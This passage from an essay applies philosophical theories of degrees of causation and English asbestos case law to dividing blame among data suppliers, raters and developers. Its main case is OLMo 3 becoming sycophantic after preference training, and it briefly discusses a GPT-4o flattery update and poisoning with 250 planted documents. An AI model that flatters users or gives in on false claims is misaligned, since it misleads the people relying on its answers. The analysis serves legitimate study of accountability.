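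Individual training pairs can trigger wrong answers even when the curve is smooth. Blank and colleagues set their models to always give the same answer to the same conversation. In each of the 11,000 exchanges, the model either switched to a wrong answer or didn't, so a training pair could affect the total only by causing a switch in at least one exchange. If thousands of exchanges were each close to switching at a different point in training, the total would rise smoothly even though each switch was abrupt. Kagan allows for cases like this, in which many acts each trigger a small part of the harm.

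The results therefore support Kagan's appeal to expected effects, but that support depends on the measured curve. Budolfson was right that the number of contributors alone can't settle the matter. If 250 planted documents are a sharp threshold for teaching a model to write gibberish, someone who adds the 501st is much more like Richard's customer than Kagan's.

The Shapley value gives interchangeable pairs equal shares of the rise whether the curve is smooth or has a single jump. A supplier's share of 1/125,000 could therefore reflect a pair that made a small difference or one that made none. An influence function is designed to distinguish these cases, although retraining can't confirm its score for a single pair.

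The results don't settle other parts of the philosophical dispute. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes Nefsky's distinction between an extremely small chance of making a difference and a chance of making only a very tiny one. A preference pair fits the first description, because it has an extremely small chance of causing a complete false answer, and a user who believes that answer has an ordinary false belief. This case can therefore be analyzed without deciding whether pain can increase imperceptibly. The results also don't show whether Nefsky is right that an act can help without making a difference, since the average pair apparently does make one.

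These results weaken the case for Parfit's appeal to groups, at least for these pairs. If each pair has a small expected effect of its own, we don't need to explain its contribution by its membership of a set. The lone torturer's excuse is also harder to accept for training data. The first 10,000 pairs had about as much effect each as the average pair, so a person who contributed one pair without thousands of others would still slightly increase the number of users who received wrong answers.

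### Users, raters and whoever chose the teachers

None of this makes the person behind a single pair blameworthy. Parfit's torturers know what the machine does and believe that the others will press their buttons, but the people who wrote the prompts in OLMo 3's data could not have learned from individual pairs, however many they read, that the collection would make a model sycophantic. The prompts and answers looked harmless. The harm came from the contrast between two teachers, and only someone who knew how the developers had assembled the data could see that contrast.

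A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer, as ChatGPT users did before the GPT-4o update, can at least see the flattery. Shapira and colleagues, whose 2026 work Blank and colleagues discuss, showed that if preference data regularly rewards answers that match the user's opinion, a reward model can learn that agreement is good in general, and further training then amplifies the tendency. So users' clicks may add up in a way that the teacher pairs did not, through a preference that each user expressed. But most users don't know how much weight their clicks will have or what other users are clicking on, and they have no duty to the company to give balanced feedback. It would be unfair to blame them for the company's decision to train its model on whatever they praised most.

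Paid raters have clearer duties and more influence. Suppose a rater labels 1,000 of 125,000 pairs and, to save time, always prefers the answer that agrees with the user. If these labels had the same average effect as the teacher pairs, they would raise the sycophantic agreement rate by about 0.2 percentage points, or one extra wrong answer for every 490 objections. That is less than 1% of the total rise, but it isn't negligible for a model with many users. The effect could be larger, because openly agreeable answers may teach sycophancy more effectively than neutral ones. It could also be smaller, because other raters' honest labels may dilute it.

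The company can also limit the effect of a careless rater by having three raters vote on each pair and using the majority's choice. One careless vote then changes the label only when the other two raters disagree. If they disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the careless rater's expected effect falls to a fifth of what it was. The rater has behaved just as badly, and if the company didn't tell the raters about the voting, the rater has no reason to expect a smaller effect. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame would reflect this, since it uses what the rater expected. A measure based on the final labels would give the rater less blame because the company was careful.

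Following instructions is a better excuse for a rater than the claim that one label makes no difference. If the rulebook tells raters to choose the more supportive answer, and the company rejects work that doesn't follow it, most of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the rulebook, because that person chose the direction of all 125,000 labels.

The developers who chose OLMo 3's teachers had the same kind of control. Before generating any answers, they could have checked how much more readily one teacher gave in to objections than the other. Blank and colleagues recommend using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, which in practice could mean relying on judged pairs. The developers also selected a training method that contrasts chosen answers with rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues trained the model on only the chosen answers from the full data set, the rate rose to 21.3%. With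 six other methods that contrast the two, it was between 32.4% and 44.5%.

Even if the developers couldn't have predicted this, they could have discovered it by testing the model before and after the preference stage. They were also in a better position than anyone else to see how small effects would add up, like the engineers in Parfit's example who design nuclear reactors. Those engineers know that a one-in-a-million daily risk of catastrophic failure matters because it applies to many components in many reactors for many days. Likewise, a developer knows how many pairs go into training and roughly how many people will use the model, while the person who labels one pair usually knows neither.

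Blame therefore falls mainly on whoever could foresee and control the total effect, but an individual who knew about it is still to blame. Imagine a rater who has read the research, knows that the company trains directly on individual labels, and deliberately rewards agreement with false claims because arguing with users annoys her. On Kagan's view, she should stop because each label has a small expected harm and honest labelling would be almost as easy. On Parfit's view in *Reasons and Persons*, she acts wrongly if she expects enough other raters to do the same. Nefsky would say that her labels could help make the model deceptive while the outcome is still open. None of these views excuses her because her contribution was too small to notice, but they don't make her as blameworthy as an engineer who knowingly gave every rater the same instruction, since the engineer could have prevented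 far more of the harm.

The rater's position changes if the company would otherwise hire someone who labelled in the same way, because the expected effect of her taking the job would then be zero. Nefsky treats this as a separate problem about whether people should avoid being causes of a harm that will happen anyway. She compares it to Bernard Williams's case of George, a chemist who must decide whether to take a job in weapons research that somebody else will otherwise accept. Braham and van Hees's condition gives the rater a reason to refuse, because she could have avoided being a cause. But it doesn't excuse her if she takes the job and labels dishonestly, because nobody else is then labelling those pairs and she can label them honestly.

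## A co-written paper, a polluted lake and whether causation comes in degrees

A rater who rewards false answers and an engineer who tells every rater to do so both help make a model deceptive, but the engineer seems to be more of a cause. Braham and van Hees's index, the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value all turn comparisons like this into numbers. Some philosophers doubt that the numbers measure anything, because they think something either is a cause of an outcome or isn't.

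In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and three colleagues (2025) use their own article as an example. They describe a co-author, A, who had the guiding idea but did almost no work. Without A there might have been no paper. B put in most of the hours, on jobs that anyone could have done, such as chasing references. C wrote most of the words. Baron and colleagues argue that the question of who contributed most has no sensible answer until somebody specifies which kind of contribution they mean.

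Their argument is about causation between particular events. They don't dispute the claim that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity across a population. By the same reasoning, one can say that some kinds of training tend to make models more sycophantic than others do. The dispute is about whether one contributor can be more of a cause than another of what a model did in a particular case.

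### The case for degrees

The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that causation comes in degrees, and that the law need only decide how large a contribution makes someone liable. The philosopher Sara Bernstein thinks we need a theory of these degrees to explain how causation relates to moral responsibility. If two cars collide and one driver was texting, we blame that driver more, and a difference in causal contribution might explain why.

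Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, adds that people rely on such comparisons when they decide what to do. If bad roads cause more accidents than bad driving, it makes sense to spend the money on roads. He also answers the objection that a thing is either a cause or not. He points out that a belief is either justified or not, but one belief can still be better justified than another.

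Another objection is that when an outcome needs all of its causes, none can be more important than the rest. Demirtas imagines a tank that needs ten gallons of water. Suzy pours in seven gallons and Timmy three, and nobody else has any. Both contributions are necessary, yet Suzy seems to have contributed more.

### Oxygen and lightning

Most proposals for measuring degrees of causation are based on either necessity, meaning how close the outcome came to depending on the cause, or sufficiency, meaning how close the cause came to being enough by itself. The philosopher Robert Northcott, for example, uses a necessity measure that equates a cause's strength with how much difference it makes.

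Baron and colleagues show that necessity and sufficiency can rank causes differently, using the example of a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. Oxygen ranks higher on necessity because there could have been no fire without it, while a careless smoker might well have started one without the lightning. Lightning ranks higher on sufficiency because a fire was very likely once it struck, while forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn.

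The decision to launch the GPT-4o update resembles the oxygen. Suppose any two of the three known changes would have made the model sycophantic. Users could then have received a sycophantic model without the feedback change, but not without the launch. Yet companies launch many updates that don't make a model sycophantic, and the feedback change may well have come closer to producing the sycophancy by itself than the launch did.

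The two families also disagree about Anna and Ben, who plant documents in a training set where 250 such documents are enough to corrupt the model. If each plants 250 instead of 125, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, a necessity measure, falls from 1 to 1/2 for each of them. A sufficiency measure rises, because each contribution is now enough by itself.

Sartorio makes the same point with a recipe in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*. The main ingredient of the dish is black beans, which any other beans could replace, but it also needs a small amount of cilantro, which nothing else can replace. She thinks there is no principled way to decide which ingredient contributes more overall, and concludes that degrees of causation are an illusion.

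That conclusion is hasty. Demirtas replies that utilitarians and followers of Kant also disagree about which actions are right, and hardly anyone concludes that rightness is an illusion. But his comparison gives no reason to prefer either measure, so it doesn't help someone who has to divide blame.

### Contributing to a joint cause

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, tries to do justice to both sides. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, they surround it together. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, because neither of them surrounded it. But if her arms are longer, she contributed more to surrounding it. Similarly, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm may together cause a crash. Kaiserman thinks we can say that the drunkenness contributed more than the rain to their jointly causing the crash, but that it is a mistake to say it caused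 the crash more than the rain did.

He measures the contribution by how close each event came to being sufficient. If the events C₁ to Cₙ together caused an effect E, the contribution of Cᵢ is

P(E | Cᵢ) / [P(E | C₁) + … + P(E | Cₙ)],

where P(E | Cᵢ) is the probability of the effect given that event and the background facts that everyone is taking for granted. The contributions to any one joint causing always add up to 1. In an example from *Partial Liability* (2017), the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rainstorm. The contributions are then

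drunkenness: 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

rainstorm: 0.2/(0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.18.

Braham and van Hees's index would give each of them one half, because both were necessary to the only sufficient set. Kaiserman counts this as an advantage of his own measure. His formula doesn't determine which events were causes, so somebody has to establish that first.

An outcome with more causes than it needed has several joint causings, and an event can contribute to each of them to a different degree. Under the weighted rule for the GPT-4o update, feedback and memory were jointly enough to make the model sycophantic, and so were feedback and data. Suppose each change had an independent 50% chance of going into the update. Given the feedback change, the probability that the model becomes sycophantic is 3/4, because at least one of the other two changes must also be present. Given the memory change, the probability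 is 1/2, because feedback must also be present. Feedback's contribution to its joint causing with memory is therefore 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 0.6, and memory's is 0.4. Feedback and data likewise contribute 0.6 and 0.4 to their joint causing.

These figures depend on what might have happened as well as on what did. If each change had a 90% chance of going in, feedback's contribution would be 0.99/1.89, or about 0.52, even though OpenAI would have released the same model.

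A cause's share also depends on which facts are treated as background. Kaiserman notes that the drunkenness contributes much less to the crash if the design of the tyres and the slope of the road count as causes instead of background. A company could use this to shrink its share, as it could with Braham and van Hees's index.

Kaiserman does fix one defect of the simple formula. Suppose a supplier of harmless files usually delivers them alongside another supplier's misleading ones. Models trained on the harmless files would then often turn out deceptive, and their supplier would seem to have come close to causing the deception alone. Kaiserman replaces the ordinary probability with the probability of the outcome if someone had intervened to bring about the event, independently of what usually accompanies it. Here, that is the probability of deception if someone had added the harmless files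 regardless of what else was in the delivery.

### Cutting out the middleman

Baron and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to blame some contributors more than others and that this requires something that comes in degrees, but they deny that it has to be causation. They discuss a case from Sartorio's *More of a Cause?* (2020) in which X, Y and Z each release ten litres of toxic liquid. All of X's liquid pollutes a lake. Y's evaporates completely, and Z's evaporates except for one drop.

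X and Z are causes of the pollution and Y is not. Sartorio observes that if causal contribution doesn't come in degrees, X and Z are equally blameworthy. Z would then be more to blame than Y because of one drop, but no less to blame than X despite a difference of nearly ten litres. The same problem could arise with three suppliers who each send a developer 10,000 misleading documents, if the developer's filter lets through all of the first supplier's, none of the second's and one of the third's.

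Baron and colleagues reply that X caused more pollution than Z did, which is a claim about the size of the effect. It can be true even if X was no more of a cause than Z, so anyone who wants to blame X more can cite the amount of pollution each caused.

The amount of harm isn't always the right thing to look at. In another of their examples, one company director loses a million dollars through the sort of mild negligence that many directors get away with. A second loses a hundred thousand by taking out unauthorised loans and ignoring basic checks, and the company goes bankrupt. The second director was more negligent, and we can say so without claiming that he was more of a cause of the bankruptcy.

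Baron and colleagues then argue more generally that anyone who says one event was more of a cause than another must be able to explain why, perhaps by saying that it made the outcome more probable or came closer to being necessary. Whatever the explanation, it can justify the difference in blame without appealing to degrees of causation, a move they call "cutting out the middleman".

This argument shows only that we could do without degrees of causation. As they acknowledge, the same argument would work against causation itself if we analysed it in terms of what would have happened otherwise. Their reason for preferring to do without degrees is the number of rival measures. Besides necessity and sufficiency, philosophers have proposed closeness in time, the amount of energy transferred and the strength of a causal power. In the case of the co-written paper, A's co-authors may owe A the most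 gratitude for the idea, yet also expect A to do the rewriting because A has done so little. Each comparison matters for some purpose, and calling one of them the true degree of causation would wrongly suggest that it matters most for every purpose.

Could one combine the measures into an overall ranking? Baron and colleagues argue that Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, rules this out. The theorem is about methods that turn several rankings of three or more options into one. No such method can satisfy all of these conditions:

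- It works for any combination of rankings.
- If every ranking puts one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two options doesn't depend on where a third option stands.
- No single ranking always decides the result.

A simple majority vote among the measures shows the difficulty. Suppose they rank the co-authors like this:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
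| Importance of ideas | A | B | C |
| Hours worked | B | C | A |
| Words written | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three measures, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so there is no overall winner.

The theorem applies when the measures provide only rankings. Hours and words can be counted, so someone willing to say how many hours a good idea was worth could add everything up without breaking any of the four conditions. The argument therefore doesn't prove that a combined measure is impossible. But the exchange rate would have to come from the purpose of the comparison, such as dividing royalties or deciding who does the corrections, and not from facts about causation alone. That is enough to establish most of what Baron and colleagues want to show.

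### A measured rise and a single false answer

OLMo 3's sycophantic agreement rate rose by 19.1 percentage points during preference training. This rise is measurable, so we can ask how much of it came from the teacher pairs, which two Qwen models wrote, and how much from the judged pairs, whose answers GPT-4.1 compared.

The answer is less straightforward than it was for the lake, where X's ten litres and Z's drop simply add up. The effects of the two data sources don't add up in this way, so we need a rule for dividing the rise between them, and the rules disagree:

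| Measure | Teacher pairs | Judged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | +25.6 points | +8.6 points |
| Effect when added to the other source | +10.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Shapley value | +18.05 points | +1.05 points |
| Kaiserman's formula | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The calculation in the last row uses the rates with only one source, 38.1% and 21.1%, as the probabilities of a wrong answer, and assumes that both sources were causes. It gives the judged pairs a much larger share than the Shapley value, which gives them about 5% of the rise. This is mainly because Kaiserman's formula doesn't subtract the 12.5% of exchanges in which the model already gave in before preference training.

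Replacing degrees of causation with amounts of harm therefore leaves some of the original problem unsolved. Baron and colleagues chose cases in which each person's amount was clear, but with training data the amounts are often unclear. Still, the teacher pairs come first in every row, so someone who only wants to know which source did more to make the model sycophantic doesn't need to settle which measure is right.

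In a single exchange where a user objects to a correct answer, the model either switches to a wrong one or doesn't, so no supplier can have caused 60% of the switch. Baron and colleagues make the same point about a death with two causes.

Blank and colleagues' models always give the same answer to the same conversation, so someone with the model trained only on judged pairs could still check whether it also gave in during this exchange. If it didn't, the teacher pairs pass the but-for test for this answer, although another training run might give a different result.

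If nobody can run that check, the overall rates can still be used to work out how likely it is that a wrong answer depended on the teacher pairs. In 11,000 exchanges, the released model gave about 3,480 wrong answers, and the model without the teacher pairs gave about 2,320. If we ignore differences between training runs and the small third source of data, at least 1,160 of the released model's wrong answers, or a third, would not have occurred without the teacher pairs. A wrong answer picked at random therefore has at least a one in three chance of having depended on them. This does not mean that the teacher pairs caused a third of that answer.

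How badly each contributor behaved also comes in degrees, whether the outcome is a rate or a single answer. A developer who knew the rate and released the model anyway was more at fault than one who hadn't thought to measure it, and judging this doesn't require working out either developer's causal share.

### Degrees without a single scale

The best reply to the sceptics is that degrees of causation can exist and be useful even if there is no single correct way to measure them. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) compare degrees of causation to the quality of a diet. Nutritionists score diets in different ways and argue about which foods to count as ultra-processed, but they agree that a poor diet causes chronic disease.

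Illari and colleagues also think that the sceptics have underestimated how much they would have to explain away. Baron and colleagues suggest that when people in experiments rate causes on a scale, they may be reporting how sure they are that something was a cause at all, and cite a set of studies by O'Neill and colleagues. Illari and colleagues point out that the same studies count against this explanation. In one experiment, participants judged businesses that had dumped waste. When more businesses were involved, participants rated each as less of a cause but were no less confident. Some participants were completely sure that a business was a weak cause.

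Degrees of causation also help people decide what to change. One map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them, and a complete list of causes would be little use to anyone trying to reduce obesity. A person with diabetes whose blood sugar fell dangerously low wants to know whether exercise, insulin or breakfast contributed most, so they can prevent it next time. Similarly, a developer with a sycophantic model can start by changing the data that seems to have contributed most, then retrain the model to check whether that was a good choice.

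This reply is convincing about science and repair, but less so about blame. A developer can try another measure if the first doesn't help, but a supplier who gets too much of the blame has no comparable way to discover the error. Illari and colleagues agree with the sceptics that degrees of causation cannot set degrees of moral responsibility.

### Whether blame should follow the causal share

Someone can believe in degrees of causation without believing that blame should be proportional to them. Demirtas describes ten teenagers who push a boulder off a trapped climber. All ten are needed and push as hard as they can, but one is slightly stronger than the rest. Even if she contributed more to the rescue, it isn't obvious that she deserves more praise.

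Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, defend the proportional view, provided that everything else relevant to responsibility is equal. They argue that it works only with a sufficiency measure. In their main examples, companies dump chemicals into a river, and ten units are just enough to kill a species of fish:

| Units dumped | Chockler and Halpern's degree for company A | Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs's view of A's contribution |
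|---|---|---|
| A 10 | 1 | sufficient alone |
| A 9, B 1 | 1 | greater than B's |
| A 5, B 5 | 1 | less than if A had dumped 10 |
| A 10, B 10 | 1/2 | the same as if A had acted alone |
| A 10, B 10, C 10 | 1/3 | the same as if A had acted alone |

The second row is a problem for necessity measures because they give both companies the maximum, although A dumped nine times as much. The last two rows matter more for blame. If A's responsibility fell whenever another company dumped enough to kill the fish, polluters could reduce their guilt by encouraging others to pollute. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs quote the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's sarcastic advice: "Just invite a few more friends to participate". They follow Kaiserman in calling this error the pie fallacy, the belief that each outcome has a fixed amount of responsibility to divide.

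Chockler and Halpern had the opposite intuition about voters in an 11–0 election. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs suggest that when many people do the same thing it begins to look normal, which may excuse each of them a little. Experiments that Illari and colleagues describe give Chockler and Halpern some support. A team needed only one high score to win a cooking contest, and participants gave each high scorer less causal credit when there were three than when there was one. But these experiments show how people judge causes, while Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs are asking which measure people ought to use to assign responsibility.

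The hardest comparison for their view comes from Bernstein. Two assassins who don't know about each other shoot the same victim. In one version either bullet is enough to kill him, and in the other he is so hardy that it takes both. By a sufficiency measure, each assassin contributes more when one bullet is enough. But when it takes two, each assassin could have saved the victim by not shooting, which seems to make him more blameworthy. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs treat the ability to prevent the death as a separate reason for blame. Other things are then not equal, so their principle doesn't determine which assassins are more blameworthy overall.

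This is a reasonable answer, but it means the principle has little bearing on most disputes about AI, because a developer, a data supplier and a rater nearly always differ in what they know and what they can prevent. The principle would apply most directly to two suppliers who had the same information and duties but sold different amounts of the same kind of data.

Even then, a sufficiency measure has a version of the problem it is meant to solve. Each person's contribution shrinks if people divide the necessary amount among themselves, though not if they invite friends to add more than the outcome needs. One person who plants all 250 documents has done enough to corrupt the model. If 250 people plant one each, none of them comes close to doing enough, so on this measure each has only a tiny degree of responsibility. Parfit's thousand torturers would also be nearly blameless, since each presses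 a button that has almost no effect by itself. If Parfit was right that they act just as wrongly as when each tortured a victim alone, blame is not proportional to closeness to sufficiency.

Luck is another difficulty. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs describe a company whose pollution would be enough to kill the fish if another company's chemicals didn't happen to neutralise part of it. On their view, the first company is less responsible because of something it didn't control. They accept that the principle allows this kind of luck, and leave open whether it is a serious problem.

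The lake example suggests that condemnation and cleanup costs should be divided differently. X, Y and Z released the same amount of the same liquid, and if they knew the same things, their cases differed only in the weather. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what each had reason to expect, so it would be the same for all three. That seems right for condemnation, even of Y, who was merely lucky, but X should probably pay almost all of the cleanup bill.

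## Asbestos exposure by several employers and how courts divide a harm

Somebody has to pay to clean a polluted lake, even if philosophers can't agree on how much each polluter contributed. English courts have often faced this problem in claims by people who breathed dangerous dust, sometimes at several workplaces over many years. The courts first decide whether a defendant must compensate the victim, and the defendants then argue about how to share the cost.

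### Dust from more than one source

In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, from silica dust. Some of the dust was in the air because his employer had breached its duty, and some would have been there anyway. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held the employer liable because its breach had made a material contribution to the disease. In the UK Supreme Court case *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips called this an important exception to the but-for test.

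Lawyers call pneumoconiosis a divisible disease, because its severity depends on how much dust the person inhales. The employer paid for all of it only because it never argued that it should pay for less. Later courts have held each defendant liable only for its own share of a divisible disease, even when they could only estimate the shares roughly. Mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes, is indivisible, because more asbestos makes a person more likely to get it but doesn't make the cancer worse once it has started. A rise in how often a model agrees sycophantically is more like a divisible disease, while a single false answer is indivisible.

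The next step was McGhee v National Coal Board (1972). McGhee worked in hot brick kilns and developed dermatitis from the dust. His employer was not at fault for the dust, but it should have provided showers so that he could wash before cycling home. Nobody could tell whether a shower would have prevented the disease, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because the lack of showers had materially increased the risk.

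The House of Lords refused to extend this reasoning in Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1988), where a premature baby had gone blind. Doctors had negligently given him too much oxygen, but any of four other conditions might have caused the blindness instead. Judges later explained that the cases differed because only brick dust could have caused McGhee's dermatitis.

The same distinction could decide a dispute about training data. If two suppliers sold a developer documents containing the same false claim, the case would resemble McGhee, since both sets of documents affect the model in the same way. If a false answer might have come from a supplier's documents, a badly designed reward or a deployer's system prompt, the case would be closer to Wilsher.

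### When nobody can identify the employer

In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), several employers had wrongly exposed each victim to asbestos. One fibre might have started the cancer, or several fibres from different jobs, and doctors could not determine whose fibres were responsible. A claimant normally has to show that a defendant's conduct was more likely than not a but-for cause of the injury. The victims could not show this for any employer, so every employer would have escaped liability. The House of Lords made an exception to this rule and held each employer liable for having materially increased the risk of the cancer.

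Lord Bingham gave a practical reason for the exception. Without it, an employer could avoid all mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom earlier employers had exposed to asbestos. Without a similar exception, a supplier of false documents could avoid blame by selling them only to developers who already had plenty.

*Fairchild* did not decide how much each employer owed. The House of Lords decided this in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). Barker had worked with asbestos for six weeks at one company in 1958, for about six months in 1962 at another that later became Corus, and for at least three short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The first company was insolvent and had no known insurer. The lower courts had ordered Corus to pay all the damages, less 20% for Barker's carelessness while self-employed.

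The majority decided that Corus owed only a share, in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if the law holds an employer liable for creating a risk, then the risk is the damage. Unlike a cancer, a risk can be divided between employers, just as a person with more raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning. He accepted that a person who caused a harm shouldn't owe less merely because someone else caused it too, but he didn't think this applied to a person who only may have caused it. Insurance Times reported that Lord Scott suggested measuring the shares by the length and intensity of each exposure and the type of asbestos involved.

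Parliament intervened the same year. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, anyone who wrongly exposes a mesothelioma victim to a significant quantity of asbestos is again liable for the whole loss. In Sienkiewicz, the Supreme Court held an employer fully liable even though it had added only 18% to the asbestos that the victim, Enid Costello, would have breathed from the general atmosphere. The Act covers only mesothelioma, so lawyers can still rely on Barker for other diseases.

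Courts have also applied material contribution outside the workplace. In Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board (2016), a hospital negligently delayed treating a man with appendicitis while an infection spread and damaged his heart and lungs. The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from Bermuda, held that the delay had materially contributed to the damage. Dyrkolbotn cites Williams and Bonnington in *A scalable approach to causal responsibility* as cases where a material contribution was enough.

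### What happens when a defendant is insolvent

When defendants are jointly and severally liable, the victim can recover the full loss from any of them. In an example that Lord Hoffmann quotes from an earlier judge, four men separately hit someone, who goes into shock and loses a month's wages. Each attacker owes the whole month's wages. An attacker who pays can recover part of the money from the others through a contribution claim. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes the victim only its own share.

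The difference matters most when someone can't pay. One of the claims that the House of Lords decided together with Barker's concerned Mr Patterson, who died of mesothelioma at 93. Four employers had wrongly exposed him to asbestos. Two of them, which accounted for 83.22% of the period of exposure, were insolvent, and so were their insurers. Smiths Dock and Vickers Armstrong accounted for the rest in roughly equal parts. If the damages were £100,000, the two rules would give these results:

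| | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|
| Smiths Dock pays | £50,000 | £8,390 |
| Vickers Armstrong pays | £50,000 | £8,390 |
| Insolvent employers pay | £0 | £0 |
| Patterson's family receives | £100,000 | £16,780 |

Under joint and several liability, the family could collect all £100,000 from Smiths Dock, which could then recover half from Vickers Armstrong. Each company would end up paying about six times its share of the exposure. Under proportionate liability, the family would lose £83,220. Someone has to bear the cost of the insolvency, and it seems fairer to put it on companies that broke their duty than on the family of the man they exposed.

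Kaiserman disagrees with the general rule and argues in *Partial Liability* that a defendant should owe damages only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to the loss. If courts adopted this view for AI, users would have nobody to sue for the share of a company that had closed. A small data supplier may well have closed by the time anyone discovers what its data did.

### Market shares and a one-in-three chance

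American courts met a similar problem with DES, a drug that pregnant women took and that injured some of their daughters many years later. About 300 companies made it over 24 years, and most daughters couldn't find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. In Sindell v Abbott Laboratories (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed injured daughters to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. In 1988 the court confirmed that no manufacturer owed more than its own share. A company might have to pay a woman it hadn't harmed, but across all the claims it would pay for roughly as much injury as its own pills had caused.

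The same reasoning could apply to a model that gives thousands of similar wrong answers. At least a third of the wrong answers that OLMo 3 gave in the test of sycophantic agreement would not have occurred without the teacher pairs. Suppose the figure was exactly a third, a supplier had sold the pairs negligently, and each of the 3,480 wrong answers cost a user £30. The users lost £104,400 altogether, of which £34,800 was due to the teacher pairs. If nobody can tell which answers those were, the supplier's bill depends on the rule:

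| Rule | Supplier pays |
|---|---|
| Each user must show that the pairs probably caused the wrong answer | £0 |
| Proportionate liability | £34,800 |
| Full liability for increasing the risk | £104,400 |

Under the first rule every user loses, because the chance that the pairs caused any particular wrong answer is one in three. Lord Phillips describes an equivalent test in Sienkiewicz: something is the probable cause of an injury if it more than doubled the risk. The teacher pairs raised the number of wrong answers by half. If they had slightly more than doubled it, the supplier would have owed compensation for every wrong answer, including those the model would have given anyway. Of the three rules, only proportionate liability makes the supplier pay for the amount of harm it caused.

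But the shares would have to reflect measured effects rather than sales. Market shares worked for DES because the companies' pills were much alike. OLMo 3's developers used equal numbers of teacher pairs and judged pairs, but the teacher pairs caused nearly all of the rise in sycophantic agreement. If damages had been divided by the number of pairs, both suppliers would have owed the same amount.

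### Dividing the bill between defendants

To hold each defendant fully liable, a court needs only to find that each was a cause, and it can do this with the NESS test without any numbers. Lando and Schweizer (2021) note in *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* that the American Law Institute's latest restatement of tort law recommends the test.

A court has to quantify each defendant's share when one claims contribution from another. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires the court to set the amount it finds just and equitable given each party's responsibility for the damage. The economists Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey have proposed using the Shapley value to calculate these shares.

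The Shapley value suits contribution claims better than blame, because the defendants have a fixed sum to divide. An error in the shares also does less damage in a contribution claim, because it moves money between wrongdoers without reducing the victim's compensation. Under proportionate liability, an error that made a solvent defendant's share too small would reduce what the victim receives.

The choice of baseline still matters. Lando and Schweizer give an example of two firms that cause harm equal to the square of their total emissions. Each firm may emit 10 units without being negligent, but firm A emits 15 and firm B emits 25. The total harm is 40², or 1,600. If both had kept to the limit, it would have been 20², or 400. The Shapley value gives different shares depending on whether we compare what they did with careful conduct or with no emissions at all:

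| Alternative for each firm | A's share | B's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emit 10 units | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Emit nothing | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

Firm A bears 25% of the total in the first row and 37.5% in the second. According to Lando and Schweizer, nearly all scholars agree that courts compare negligent conduct with careful conduct. Courts may use the other comparison if nobody can say how much harm careful conduct would have caused. For a supplier of training data, the usual approach would compare its data with a properly checked version. Most attribution experiments make a different comparison, because they retrain the model without the data.

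Once the law has settled what victims can recover, disputes turn to how to divide the liability. In a later asbestos case, Zurich Insurance v International Energy Group, the UK Supreme Court observed that disputes were gradually shifting from victims' claims to claims between those responsible and their insurers.

### Whether the rules encourage care

The threat of paying damages should also persuade people to be careful. Suppose two suppliers each sell a developer a data set, and false documents in either one would be enough to cause a £100 loss. The first supplier could keep false documents out of its data set by spending £20 on checks, and the second by spending £60.

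If neither supplier checks its documents and the law requires the but-for test, neither has to pay, because the other's documents would have caused the loss anyway. A supplier that expects the other to be careless therefore has no reason to spend anything on checking. Economists had long known that careful behaviour by everyone could be stable under this rule, since a supplier that was careless alone would owe the full £100. Lando and Schweizer showed that carelessness by everyone can be stable too, but only when the effects of each party's negligence don't add up to the total harm.

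Under either the NESS test or the Shapley value, the suppliers would not both choose to be careless. If both were careless, both would be liable, and an equal split would cost them £50 each. The first would rather spend £20 on checks. The second would then be liable for the full £100, so it would rather spend £60 on its own checks. Lando and Schweizer find that both rules work essentially because the victim receives full compensation. If both suppliers are careless, they pay £100 in total, while checks by both cost only £80, so carelessness can't be cheaper for both.

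They prefer the Shapley value, partly because it can take account of negligence that happens to prevent a loss. In their example, a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, and a nurse saves the patient's life by forgetting to give it. The judged pairs helped in a similar way, by diluting the effect of OLMo 3's teacher pairs.

This result assumes that the parties act at the same time. In an AI supply chain they usually don't, because the developer can inspect a supplier's data before training on it. The result also assumes that victims sue and that defendants can pay. A user who loses £30 by believing a chatbot is unlikely to go to court, and if hardly anyone does, careless suppliers and developers will pay much less than the harm they cause.

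Lando and Schweizer's argument covers only negligent people, so it leaves out many contributors to a model, such as someone who posted an honest mistake on a forum. In *Comparative Causation*, Parisi and Fon consider dividing a loss by causal contribution even when nobody was at fault. Hugo Grotius noted in 1625 that many nations already split a loss between the parties if neither had been negligent. Parisi and Fon's economic model shows that dividing a loss by causal contribution alone has limits as a way to encourage the right amount of care and activity.

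### AI suppliers, developers and deployers

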